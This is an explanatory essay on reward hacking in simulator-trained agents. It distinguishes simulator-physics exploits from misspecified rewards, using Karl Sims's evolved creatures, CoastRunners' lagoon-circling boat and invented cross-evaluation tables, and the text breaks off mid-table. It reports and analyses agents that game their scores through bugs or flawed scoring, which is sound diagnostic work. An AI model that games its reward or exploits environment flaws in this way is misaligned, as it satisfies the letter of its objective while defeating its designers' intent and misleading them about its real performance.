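# Simulator Errors and Reward Errors: Telling Apart Two Causes of Gaming by AI Agents

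## Two things a simulator-trained agent can exploit, and how to tell which

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that earns higher scores. Trial and error on a physical robot is slow, expensive and hard on the machine, so engineers often train the agent in a simulator, which is software that computes how a robot, vehicle or other system would respond to each action. They then move the trained agent to the setting where they want to use it.

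Agents trained in simulators sometimes reach very high scores with behaviour that is useless to their designers. This can happen because the simulator computes the wrong consequences, so the agent learns a movement no real robot could make. It can also happen because the scoring is wrong, so the agent learns something a real robot could do but the designers didn't want.

Many authors use one term, either "specification gaming" or "reward hacking", for any behaviour that satisfies the letter of a task but misses its purpose, whether the agent exploits an error in the reward or in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, uses "reward hacking" as the common name and then divides it by cause. According to the paper, designers generally have to revise what they reward if the reward is flawed, and usually have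 to change the training environment if it has bugs or lacks constraints. The paper calls the boundary "fuzzy" because reward and environment together specify the task. This is a fair point about definitions, but measurement can often show which error a particular trained agent exploits, provided somebody can state what the designers wanted and what the simulator was supposed to copy.

### Policy, reward, dynamics and return

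At any moment the simulated world is in some state, such as the position and speed of every joint in a robot. Training changes the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The dynamics are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and action. These rules are code in a simulator and physics in the real world. The reward is the number the agent receives at each step. A walking robot might receive one point for every centimetre it moves forward and lose fifty for falling over.

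The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Researchers usually count later rewards for less, by multiplying the reward at step *t* by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, ten points two steps from now count as 8.1. Chance can enter through the policy or through the dynamics, so the same policy may earn different returns on different runs. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, follow the usual convention and define the value of a policy as its expected return, meaning the average over the runs it could produce. Written out with everything it depends on, the value is

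J(policy; reward, dynamics).

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates the last two arguments cleanly. Its term for a problem with the reward left blank is an "environment", and its term for a problem with the dynamics left blank is a "task". The paper also gives the value in a form that shows what each argument contributes:

J is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for the pair multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy visits it.

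The policy and the dynamics determine the number of visits, and the reward determines what each visit is worth. A shop bill likewise combines quantities and prices, and it can be wrong because somebody miscounted the goods or mistyped a price.

### A departure in the reward or a departure in the dynamics

Training uses the coded reward, which is the score the program computes, and the simulated dynamics. The designers want the agent to achieve their intended objective under the dynamics of the target setting, which is wherever the behaviour has to work, such as on a real robot or in an actual game. Training therefore increases J(policy; coded, simulated), while success is J(policy; intended, target).

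Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the coded reward and the intended objective that would mislead an optimiser even if the simulator were exact. Skalse and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the coded reward gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other two rooms. Cleaning only the attic therefore scores 1, and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, but the owner values these plans at 1 and 2. The coded reward ranks the two plans in the wrong order, and a more accurate simulation of the house would not correct the ranking.

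Skalse and colleagues base their formal definition on this reversal. They call two reward functions "hackable" if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Differences that never reverse a ranking do not count. For example, a coded reward that gives credit for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is incomplete, yet it does not reverse the ranking of any two cleaning plans.

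Dynamics exploitation means gaining a high score through transitions that the simulator allows and the target setting does not. The reward can be exactly what the designers wanted. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the definition by Skalse and colleagues by keeping the reward fixed and varying the dynamics. Two sets of dynamics are exploitable if some policy scores higher than another under one set and lower under the other. The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large.

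Roboticists arrived at similar notation from the practical side. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as a function of the policy and of the simulator's physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, with one reward function throughout. Their analysis explains why training seeks out simulator errors even when nobody has made a gross mistake. Suppose that a simulator overrates some policies and underrates others, with no lean in either direction. An optimiser that picks the policy with the highest simulated score will tend to pick one that the simulator overrates. Muratore and colleagues name the resulting overestimate the "simulation optimization bias":

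bias = E[best average return over a sample of simulators] − best expected return over all simulators ≥ 0.

In their illustration, a person sits in a catapult on either Mars or Venus without knowing which. The person wants to fly as low as possible and can only set the extension of the spring. If the record of past launches includes too many on Mars, the spring extension that works best on that record will suit Mars too well, and the flight predicted from the record will on average be lower than the actual one. The goal of a low flight stays the same throughout. The analysis assumes that the target setting lies within the range of simulators from which the sample is drawn, so it does not cover a bug that every version of the simulator contains.

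### Cross-evaluation

A high J(policy; coded, simulated) can occur with either fault or with neither. Cross-evaluation distinguishes these cases by scoring one trained policy, unchanged, under all four combinations of reward (coded or intended) and dynamics (simulated or target).

The following numbers are invented and describe a legged robot that is meant to travel along a course. Its coded reward gives points for passing checkpoints and, through an oversight, gives them again every time the robot passes the same one. A glitch in its simulator makes the floor throw the robot forward when a foot presses into it at a certain angle.

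| Policy | Coded reward in simulator | Intended objective in simulator | Coded reward in reality | Intended objective in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Launching off the physics glitch | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Circling a checkpoint | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Circling by means of the glitch | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Walking earns 10 under either reward, both in the simulator and in reality. The glitch launch moves the simulated robot along the course faster than walking does, so in the simulator it earns a high return under either reward. In reality, the robot presses its foot against the floor and doesn't move. The launch's return stays high when the reward changes but drops sharply when the dynamics change, which indicates dynamics exploitation.

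Ordinary circling has the reverse pattern. A real robot can circle a checkpoint as well as a simulated one can, so the coded return is still 30 in reality, but circling scores nothing on the intended objective in either place. This makes it a case of reward misspecification. Glitch circling uses the faulty floor to get round the checkpoint more often, which gives it the highest figure in the table, but only for coded return in the simulator.

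The columns also show what the agent would learn after each repair, if training finds the best of the four policies. With no repair, the agent learns glitch circling, which scores 40. If the designers repair only the reward, the agent trains on the intended objective in the unrepaired simulator, where the glitch launch scores highest, with 20 against 10 for walking. If they repair only the simulator, the agent trains on the coded reward under realistic dynamics, where circling scores highest, with 30. Walking scores highest only when the designers make both repairs, because every other policy then scores 0.

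If a team made these repairs one at a time, the first would lower the training score from 40 to 20 or 30 but leave the real robot as useless as before. The team could easily conclude that it had fixed the wrong thing.

The table also makes the test look easier than it is. Its four columns share one scale, but in practice the coded reward may run into the thousands while the intended objective is a count of completed courses, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Rankings within a column avoid this problem because they have no units, which is why the test needs a policy that exploits nothing, such as walking, for comparison. Some objectives cannot be written as a formula, so someone has to judge the behaviour directly.

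Keeping the policy fixed also matters, because if the agent is retrained after a change, its new score reflects both the changed conditions and a changed policy. Retraining does show what the agent would learn now, which is useful for planning repairs. Changing several things at once makes the result even harder to interpret. In *PhySA*, a study of rewards for smooth walking in simulated humanoids, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) moved their method to a different simulator and a different robot body, the Unitree G1, in one step. They found no significant gain in smoothness and say they cannot attribute this to either change alone.

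One line of Fu and colleagues' reward code became misspecified when they moved to the G1 robot. It gave a bonus while the robot's height was at least 1.1 metres, which was reasonable for the previous robot, but the G1 stands at 0.793 metres and so never received the bonus. After correcting the threshold, they still measured no significant improvement across 38 settings. They had not tested a G1 in the original simulator, which would have separated the effect of the robot from that of the simulator.

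### Two senses of "both"

Engineers may trace a failure to both the simulator and the reward, and this can describe two situations that call for different work.

In one situation the system has two independent faults, each with its own exploit. The glitch launch depends only on the faulty floor, and ordinary circling depends only on the faulty checkpoint rule. If the designers fix only one fault, the other exploit still earns more reward than walking, so they have to fix both.

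In the other situation, a single exploit needs both faults. Glitch circling earns 40 when the floor and the checkpoint rule are both wrong, and 0 if either is right. Suppose walking and glitch circling were the only available policies. Repairing either the reward or the simulator would leave walking ahead by 10 to 0, so the designers could make whichever repair was easier and skip the other.

The full table contains both situations. The designers observe glitch circling, which disappears after either repair. If they stop after one repair, they will get the glitch launch or ordinary circling in its place. Suppose they report that they changed the reward and the strange behaviour went away. The report is true, but a simulator fault may have played an equal part and still be in the code. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing the behaviour to whichever part was repaired.

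### Why the division of blame depends on the order

Designers may also want to know how much of the shortfall each fault explains. The gap between apparent and real success is

J(policy; coded, simulated) − J(policy; intended, target).

There are two routes from the apparent value to the real one. An analyst can correct the reward first:

- reward part = J(policy; coded, simulated) − J(policy; intended, simulated)
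- dynamics part = J(policy; intended, simulated) − J(policy; intended, target)

Or the analyst can correct the dynamics first:

- dynamics part = J(policy; coded, simulated) − J(policy; coded, target)
- reward part = J(policy; coded, target) − J(policy; intended, target)

Either way, the two parts add up to the whole gap. Here is the split for the four policies, with reality as the target setting.

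| Policy | Gap | Correcting the reward first | Correcting the dynamics first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0 | reward 0, dynamics 0 | reward 0, dynamics 0 |
| Glitch launch | 20 | reward 0, dynamics 20 | reward 0, dynamics 20 |
| Circling | 30 | reward 30, dynamics 0 | reward 30, dynamics 0 |
| Glitch circling | 40 | reward 40, dynamics 0 | reward 0, dynamics 40 |

The order in which the analyst corrects the faults makes no difference for the glitch launch or for ordinary circling. For glitch circling, whichever fault is corrected first is assigned all 40 points. Both calculations are correct. The 40 points exist only while both faults are present, so no arithmetic can determine how much each fault contributed. Averaging the two orders would assign 20 points to each fault, but this is a convention for dividing the number and doesn't help the analyst choose a repair.

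A short calculation tells the analyst in advance whether the order will matter:

J(coded, simulated) − J(intended, simulated) − J(coded, target) + J(intended, target).

The result is 0 for walking, the glitch launch and circling, and 40 for glitch circling. An intermediate case would be an exploit with returns of 40, 10, 20 and 0, in the column order of the first table. An analyst would attribute 30 points to the reward if they corrected the reward first, and 20 if they corrected the dynamics first. Two careful engineers could therefore publish different percentages for the same failure, and a reader would need to know the order each used before comparing them.

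### Checks for when reality is out of reach

Full cross-evaluation requires runs in the target setting, which may be expensive, dangerous or impossible. Teams that can do a few real runs have a partial test. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, describes the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, the Pearson correlation between policies' performance in the simulator and on the real system. A value close to 1 predicts good transfer, and a value close to 0 suggests that the agent exploited the simulation.

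Across the four policies in the worked table, the correlation between coded reward in the simulator and in reality is 0, which correctly points to exploitation. For only walking and ordinary circling, the correlation is 1, although circling is worthless. The correlation tests the simulator's dynamics, so it doesn't detect a wrong reward that transfers perfectly.

With no real runs at all, engineers have to rely on substitutes.

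An engineer can check whether a suspicious policy exploits simulator errors by replaying it with a smaller time step and seeing whether the behaviour survives. A physics simulator advances the world in small steps, often a few thousandths of a second long, and errors enter at each step. *dm_control* (2020), which describes a widely used package of simulated control tasks, notes that smaller steps are more stable but need more computation, and that learning agents are very good at finding and exploiting instabilities.

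*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, describes a case that this check should catch. A simulator used longer steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to shed most of their bodies, which made the step long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed the creature upward to correct the impossible position. With a short step, the program should detect the contact while the cells are still near the surface, and most of the push should disappear.

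A smaller step reduces only the errors that come from the jumps. It doesn't correct a floor with the wrong friction or a simulated motor that can deliver unlimited force. The check can also suggest an exploit where there is none, because changing the step size can change how a score is measured. Fu and colleagues retrained their humanoid with a coarser step of one sixtieth of a second, keeping the number of decisions per simulated second the same. Joint acceleration, their measure of jerky motion, rose nearly fivefold, although their reward was meant to keep it low. They attribute the rise to brief spikes in force at each contact with the ground, which the standard setting averages over five substeps.

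Engineers can also run the policy in a second physics engine, in the hope that it doesn't share the first one's bugs. But policies that exploit no bug often fail this test too. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained agents on simple balancing and running tasks in one engine and tested them in others, with 100 random seeds for each combination and 100 test runs for each trained agent. In one task, cart-pole, the agent keeps a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. Agents trained in the Bullet engine with PPO, a common algorithm, scored about 195 there, close to the maximum of 200. The same agents scored about 25 in OpenAI Gym's version of the task and about 13 in the ODE engine.

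An agent can balance a pole without exploiting a glitch, and agents trained in Gym and in ODE also scored about 195 in the engines they were trained in. The size of the drop also depends on which engine the agent was trained in. On a related pendulum task, agents trained in Bullet with another algorithm, TD3, fell from 182 to about 2 in MuJoCo, while agents trained in MuJoCo fell only from 199 to 112 in Bullet. Part of such a drop may come from differences in how programmers set up the task in each engine. A drop in a second engine is therefore weak evidence on its own that an agent exploits simulator errors, and the engineer should check whether the suspicious policy's score drops much further than an ordinary policy's.

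A policy whose score stays the same in a second engine may still be exploiting a simulator error, because both engines can share an approximation, such as treating a rubber foot as perfectly rigid, and produce the same wrong answer. The second engine is also not necessarily more accurate than the first. Erez, Tassa and Todorov, in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, had to devise new numerical measures of simulation performance to compare five engines, since roboticists found it hard to tell which tool would suit a given project.

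It also helps to confirm that the original result was solid. Fu and colleagues report a 59.5% reduction in joint acceleration in MuJoCo, but that figure came from a single training run. When they repeated the comparison in MuJoCo over three random seeds, the reduction was 7.2% and not statistically significant. The 59.5% reduction almost disappeared in another simulator, IsaacLab, with the same robot body. This could mean that the benefit existed only in MuJoCo's physics, which their time-step experiment gives some support to, but there may have been little benefit to lose.

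A person watching the simulated behaviour can catch ordinary circling, which would pass both checks because changing the step or the engine leaves the coded reward as it was. The viewer applies a rough version of the intended objective in the simulator and would easily see that the robot is going round in circles. The glitch launch is harder to catch. It scores 20 in the simulator by the intended objective, because the simulated robot does cover the course, so the viewer must also notice that the motion is physically impossible. This is easy when a robot shoots through the air and very hard when the floor adds a little energy at every step.

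Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged clips of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the only available angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues.

Using an AI model as the judge instead of a person introduces other errors. Fu and colleagues asked four commercial vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, to rate clips of walking humanoids for aesthetic quality. All four gave higher marks to jerkier motion, with an average correlation of 0.66. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models interpret large limb movements as confidence, as sports viewers do, and point out that a still frame contains no information about acceleration. The simulator's own records are a better source than video for forces, accelerations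 and energy.

The *dm_control* developers tested their tasks for the two faults separately. They ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised the designs until the physics was stable and "non-exploitable" and at least one agent solved the task correctly. This routine is sensible, but it can only rule out exploits that those agents could find. Skalse and colleagues cite a later result on Half-Cheetah, a much-studied simulated runner from another set of tasks, in which an agent discovered a cartwheeling gait that outperformed earlier ones by so much that it broke the simulator. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), an earlier description of the *dm_control* tasks, calls the underlying tendency "Sims' Law", after Karl Sims, who warned in 1994 that optimisation would find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, down to round-off errors.

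## Karl Sims's evolved creatures: both faults in one system

In 1994, at the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, Karl Sims bred virtual animals to swim, walk, jump and follow a light. Some gained speed or height from errors in his simulator's physics. Others gained speed in a way that real physics allows but that he didn't want, because his measure of success rewarded it. Sims wrote both the physics and the scoring, and he had to repair both.

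### How Sims bred and scored the creatures

Each creature consisted of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its controller was a network of small functions, such as sums, products and oscillators, which took sensor readings as input and sent forces to the joints. One genetic description encoded both the blocks and the controller, so both could change together. The description could refer to itself, so instructions for one leg segment could produce a whole leg.

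*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes a program that used artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning. The program tested each creature on a task, then copied, combined and randomly mutated the genes of the most successful to produce the next generation. Sims typically kept the best fifth of 300 creatures and ran the process for 50 to 100 generations. The creatures did not learn during their lives, but the distinction between simulator errors and reward errors still applies. A creature's design takes the place of the policy, and its score, which Sims called fitness, is the coded reward. The program computed each creature's fitness once, after a test of perhaps ten simulated seconds.

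Sims scored walking by speed, ignoring vertical movement, and jumping by the greatest height that the creature's lowest part reached. For swimming, he measured how far the centre of mass got from its starting point, which favoured swimming straight over swimming in circles. He also gave extra weight to speed near the end of the test, which favoured steady swimming over a single push.

The simulator calculated the acceleration of every block from the forces on it, then moved the creature forward by a small time step. In the published version, it took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second. When two blocks collided, it pushed them apart with an impulse at high speed or a spring force at low speed. To simulate water, Sims turned gravity off and added a drag force on each moving surface, proportional to the surface's area and speed. The water never moved, so a creature could not create a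 current or a wake.

Someone building a swimming robot would have to count that still water as an error in the dynamics. Sims wanted realistic-looking motion for computer graphics and mentioned real robots only as a possibility for later work. The target setting for his creatures is therefore ordinary mechanics, in which a body cannot gain energy or momentum from nothing. This standard is looser than a roboticist would need, but strict enough to separate the cases below.

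### Creatures that fell over

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Sims co-wrote, describes his first attempts to evolve walking. The program scored each creature by its average speed along the ground over ten seconds. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like movements, but they evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

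A real tower can do this too. Imagine a uniform rod of mass *m* and height *h* that topples from upright without its base slipping. Its centre of mass starts at a height of *h*/2, so the fall releases energy of *mgh*/2, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². All of this becomes energy of rotation. For a rod turning about one end, with its tip moving at speed *u*, the energy of rotation is *mu*²/6. Therefore

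*mgh*/2 = *mu*²/6, which gives *u* = √(3*gh*).

The tip of a 10-metre rod reaches the ground at about 17 m/s, or just over 60 km/h, without any muscles or error in the physics.

However, the tip is moving straight down when it lands, and Sims's walking score ignored vertical speed, so the fall was worth less to a creature than 17 m/s suggests. The fall earns a score because it moves the rod's centre of mass 5 metres to one side. Averaged over a ten-second test, that is 0.5 m/s. A 1-metre rod would score only 0.05 m/s, so a creature could multiply its score by ten just by growing ten times taller. Walking is much harder to evolve, because the limbs and the controller have to suit each other before the creature can travel any distance.

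Even a perfect simulator would have let the towers fall, so the fault was in the fitness measure and the test conditions. The score counted movement from the first moment, and a tall creature started with potential energy from its height. If every creature had started flat on the ground, average speed would have been a reasonable measure of walking.

Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before scoring began. The program ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum height. Without friction, the ground cannot push a creature sideways, so its centre of mass drops straight down and it cannot prop itself up on splayed legs. The program then restored friction and muscle forces for the test.

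This fix is best described as a reward repair, because it stopped the initial fall from earning points without changing the physics of the scored period. An engineer who considers the starting position part of the environment could reasonably classify it differently. Either way, a more accurate simulator would not have helped.

Letting a limp body collapse before the test removes only the energy that the body releases on its own. A tower with a broad base could stay upright while it settled and then topple at the first push from a muscle. Sims faced the falling problem again when he made creatures compete in pairs for control of a cube. Each contest lasted eight seconds, and a creature scored more for ending close to the cube and for keeping its opponent away. He again let the bodies collapse first, and he also started each creature behind a plane that slanted up and away from the cube, so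 taller creatures had to start further back. Some creatures still reached the cube by stretching out and falling forward onto it.

Sims described simply falling onto the cube as "inelegant", a word that Hayles, in *The Power of Simulation*, identifies as a sign of the designer's intentions. Both the contest rules and the physics allowed falling. Sims objected because it wasn't what he wanted to see, and such preferences are the part of an intended objective that is easiest to leave out of a formula.

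*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes a similar problem that Peter Krcah later had with jumping creatures on a different simulation platform. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then scored the height of the block that had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times better. Each was a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

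Krcah was right to change the reward, but the new reward was still wrong. Sims's own jumping score used the lowest part of the creature. If a program rechecks which part is lowest at each moment, this somersault earns little, because the head becomes the lowest part as it falls.

### Creatures that hit themselves

N. Katherine Hayles, then a professor of English at the University of California, Los Angeles, writes that some of Sims's creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. She attributes this to a bug in how the simulated world handled conservation of momentum.

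When a paddle hits the body it belongs to, it pushes the body one way and the body pushes the paddle equally hard the other way. The two pushes cancel, so the creature gains no overall momentum. For the same reason, an astronaut floating in space cannot get moving by slapping their own knees. Suppose a faulty program gives the body 10 units of momentum forward but the paddle only 9 units backward. Each blow then adds 1 unit of forward momentum, and a creature that hits itself ten times a second gains 10 units a second. These numbers are invented, since Hayles does not describe the faulty code, but any error of this kind would reward a creature for hitting itself.

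Hayles clearly places the paddles in Sims's simulator, but her account is second-hand. She worked from his video and papers and from long discussions with Nicholas Gessler, who had obtained the video from Sims. She cites no passage by Sims for the paddles. She also gets another detail slightly wrong, writing that Sims used a formula to set tall competitors further back, when he used the slanting plane.

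*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Sims co-wrote, supports the main point. It describes an error in his collision code that affected creatures evolving to jump. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. This may be the bug that Hayles describes or a related one. The creatures in the previous section that shed most of their cells and vibrated across the ground came from another simulator, which Nick Cheney and colleagues used to evolve soft robots.

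Sims patched the simulator, and the creatures then evolved jumps that obeyed the laws of physics. A better score would have been hard to devise, because height off the ground was what he wanted. He could have penalised creatures for touching themselves, but this would also have ruled out harmless movements and left the collision code wrong.

Rerunning the simulation with smaller time steps might not have revealed the error that the paddles exploited. If the code divides the momentum of a blow incorrectly, the creature gains the same false momentum from each blow at any step size. A more direct check is to turn off gravity, drag and the ground and add up the momentum of all the blocks. In a correct simulator, the total stays constant however the creature moves.

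### Swimmers that gained energy by twitching

The swimmers exploited an error that does depend on the time step. Sims's simulator originally calculated the creatures' motion with Euler's method, the simplest step-by-step method. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that this worked well for typical movements but accumulated errors during fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the energy they gained from the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

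The explicit form of Euler's method takes the velocity and acceleration at the start of a step and treats both as constant until the step ends. This causes trouble for anything that swings back and forth, because the force on it changes throughout the swing. Consider a weight on a spring with displacement *x*, velocity *v* and frequency *ω*, measured in radians per second. (One full swing is about 6.3 radians.) Its acceleration is −*ω*²*x*, so a step of length *s* gives

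new *x* = *x* + *vs*

new *v* = *v* − *ω*²*xs*.

For each kilogram, the energy is ½(*v*² + *ω*²*x*²). If the new values are put into this formula, the terms that contain a single *s* cancel, and what remains is

new energy = old energy × (1 + (*ωs*)²).

The real spring keeps its energy constant. In the simulation, the energy rises at every step because the square is always positive. Durham University's lecture notes *Harmonic motion* derive the equivalent result for a pendulum with small swings and conclude that Euler's method is bound to fail whatever the step size.

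The error depends strongly on frequency. For a few examples, the table gives the factor by which the energy grows in one simulated second.

| Time step | Slow swing, 10 rad/s | Fast twitch, 100 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 2.7 | about 10³⁰ |
| 0.001 s | 1.11 | about 21,000 |
| 0.0001 s | 1.01 | 2.7 |

With a step of 0.01 seconds, the slow swing gains 1% in energy at each step, so its energy grows by a factor of 2.7 over a hundred steps. The fast twitch, at about 16 swings a second, doubles its energy at every step. Making a movement ten times faster makes the error per step a hundred times larger, which explains why twitching helped the creatures so much more than slow paddling.

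A swimmer also loses energy to drag, and this can hide the error. Suppose drag slows the weight with an acceleration of −*cv*, where *c* is a constant. Averaged over a swing, the energy then changes at each step by a factor of

1 − *cs* + (*ωs*)².

With *c* = 2 per second and a step of 0.01 seconds, the slow swing loses 1% of its energy at each step, as a plausible swimming stroke should when no muscle drives it. The fast twitch's energy still almost doubles at each step. A programmer who watched only ordinary strokes could easily conclude that the simulator was working.

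In Sims's published system, a muscle's strength depended on the cross-sectional area of the parts it joined, while a part's mass depended on its volume. Halving a creature's length, width and height leaves its muscles with a quarter of their strength but only an eighth of the mass to move. If the earlier version had the same rules, small parts could also change direction faster than large ones, and so gain more from the error.

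These figures illustrate how the error grows, but they do not predict how fast Sims's creatures swam, because a swimmer is not a weight on a spring. If an engineer replays the fast twitch with a step of 0.001 seconds instead of 0.01, the energy grows in one second by a factor of 21,000 instead of about 10³⁰. That growth is still absurd, but the size of the change shows that the energy comes from the method of calculation. When checking the step size, the engineer should therefore look for a large change in the result and not expect the first reduction to remove the exploit. Slow movements also gain energy. For the one-metre pendulum in the Durham University notes, the formula gives energy growth in the first second of about 150% with a step of 0.1 seconds, 10% with 0.01 and 1% with 0.001. The growth never reaches zero, so even a good step size fails if the simulation runs for long enough.

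The same check hardly changes the falling tower's result. The formula for its tip speed, √(3*gh*), contains no time step. Euler's method with a step of 0.01 seconds overestimates the landing speed of the 10-metre rod by only about 0.1%, and a smaller step brings the result closer to the correct 17 m/s. In cross-evaluation, the tower would still fall and keep its coded reward under correct dynamics, while the twitching swimmer would lose its reward.

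Sims's published system replaced Euler's method with a Runge-Kutta method, which calculates the forces at several points within each step and combines them. It also estimated its own error so that it could adjust the step. This change was very probably the patch that stopped the twitching, although the published description does not mention the swimmers. For a movement with *ωs* = 1, Euler's method doubles the energy at every step, while the classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method loses about 1.2% of it.

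Runge-Kutta methods do not conserve energy exactly either. Harvey Mudd College's course page *Differential Equations* includes a test on a frictionless oscillator in which the energy slowly drifts downward. Tightening the error limits reduces the drift but doesn't remove it. A downward drift makes movement slightly harder, so a creature gains nothing from it directly, but the energy does not drift downward in every method.

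Sims did not claim to have removed every error. Alongside the warning behind "Sims' Law", which Hayles also quotes, he remarked that evolution could be a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics program, though not necessarily the most practical one. This method suits errors like the twitching, but a falling tower would not have helped him debug the program, because the program was calculating the fall correctly.

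### Both faults again in a later copy of the system

Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000, using ordinary PCs and a commercial physics engine, MathEngine. They kept most of the design but changed some of the engineering, including the shape of the blocks and the way the muscles worked. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, they report trouble with both the scoring and the physics.

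Taylor and Massey found it surprisingly difficult to write a score that rewarded moving forward. When they measured how far a swimmer's centre of mass had travelled, some creatures gave one push at the start and then coasted to a halt. This beat most of the random creatures in the early generations, and the population often got stuck there. Giving more weight to the end of the test, as Sims had done, helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. Other creatures started folded up and opened in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried instead to score each creature by how far its least-moved body part had travelled. These were problems with the reward, because real bodies can also coast and unfold.

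The physics simulation also had a separate fault. Some creatures moved too violently for the engine to simulate accurately at its usual time step of 0.05 seconds, even though the forces at their joints were limited. Errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions. A smaller step would have helped, but it would also have slowed the runs, and a run of 300 creatures over 50 to 100 generations already took four to eight hours.

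Taylor and Massey stopped the test of any creature that triggered too many engine warnings or whose parts moved impossibly fast. These checks kept bad physics from influencing which creatures reproduced, but the engine still calculated violent movements incorrectly. A later version of MathEngine seemed much more stable, but from their experience with other engines, including Havok, they expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need similar checks.

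## CoastRunners and other games: a wrong score in a world that is not a copy

Sims wanted his creatures to obey ordinary mechanics, so he could check his simulator against the laws of motion. Many agents train in video games, which usually have no such outside standard. A boat in a game may burn without sinking, but that is not a simulator error, because nobody presented the game as a model of real boats. If the designers want the agent to play that same game well, the simulated dynamics and the target dynamics are identical, so a high score for useless behaviour must come from the reward.

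### The boat that circled in a lagoon

The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course, although most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and used its score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

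The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they came back. It also caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way along the track. Its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

OpenAI also reports that the agent scored more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. This matters more for the diagnosis than the comparison with people does, because it means circling earned more points than even a very good race. If the agent had only beaten typical human players, a better racer might have outscored it, and further training might have led it back to racing.

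Later accounts change some of the details. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, says that the agent received a "shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track. A shaping reward is a bonus that designers add to help an agent learn before it can achieve the real goal. In OpenAI's account, the points for targets were the game's own score, and nobody had added them to a reward for finishing. This difference affects the repair, because a team that had added a bonus to a sound reward could remove the bonus, but OpenAI would have had no sound reward left. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) is closer to OpenAI's account when it describes the score as a proxy for winning.

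Krakovna and colleagues also note that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", and this helps to explain why the loop paid. A potential-based reward assigns a number Φ (phi) to each state and pays the agent for changes in that number:

bonus = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state).

Suppose that Φ is the distance covered along the course and that later rewards count in full, so γ = 1. A boat that moves 50 metres forward earns 50 points and loses them when it returns to where it started, so a complete circle earns nothing. In CoastRunners, every circle earned the points for three targets, so the score cannot have been potential-based.

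Other retellings get the game itself wrong. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and discuss it alongside the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of emulated Atari games, but OpenAI says it used its own training software, Universe. One version of *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database describes "a plane racing game" in which the AI flew around an island.

### Whether to blame the returning targets

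There is a serious argument for blaming the environment. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably would not have learned to circle if the track had no lagoon or the targets stood elsewhere, so they conclude that designers have to examine the whole environment and not just the reward. The returning targets strengthen this argument, because the rule that brings them back is part of the dynamics, and without it the loop would stop earning points even if the scoring stayed the same.

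We can test the argument with invented numbers. Suppose a race takes 120 seconds and passes 30 targets worth 10 points each. A lap of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and hits three targets.

| Rule for targets and measure of success | Racing | Circling for 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Targets return, game score | 300 | 360 |
| Targets do not return, game score | 300 | 30 |
| Targets return, races finished | 1 | 0 |
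| Targets do not return, races finished | 1 | 0 |

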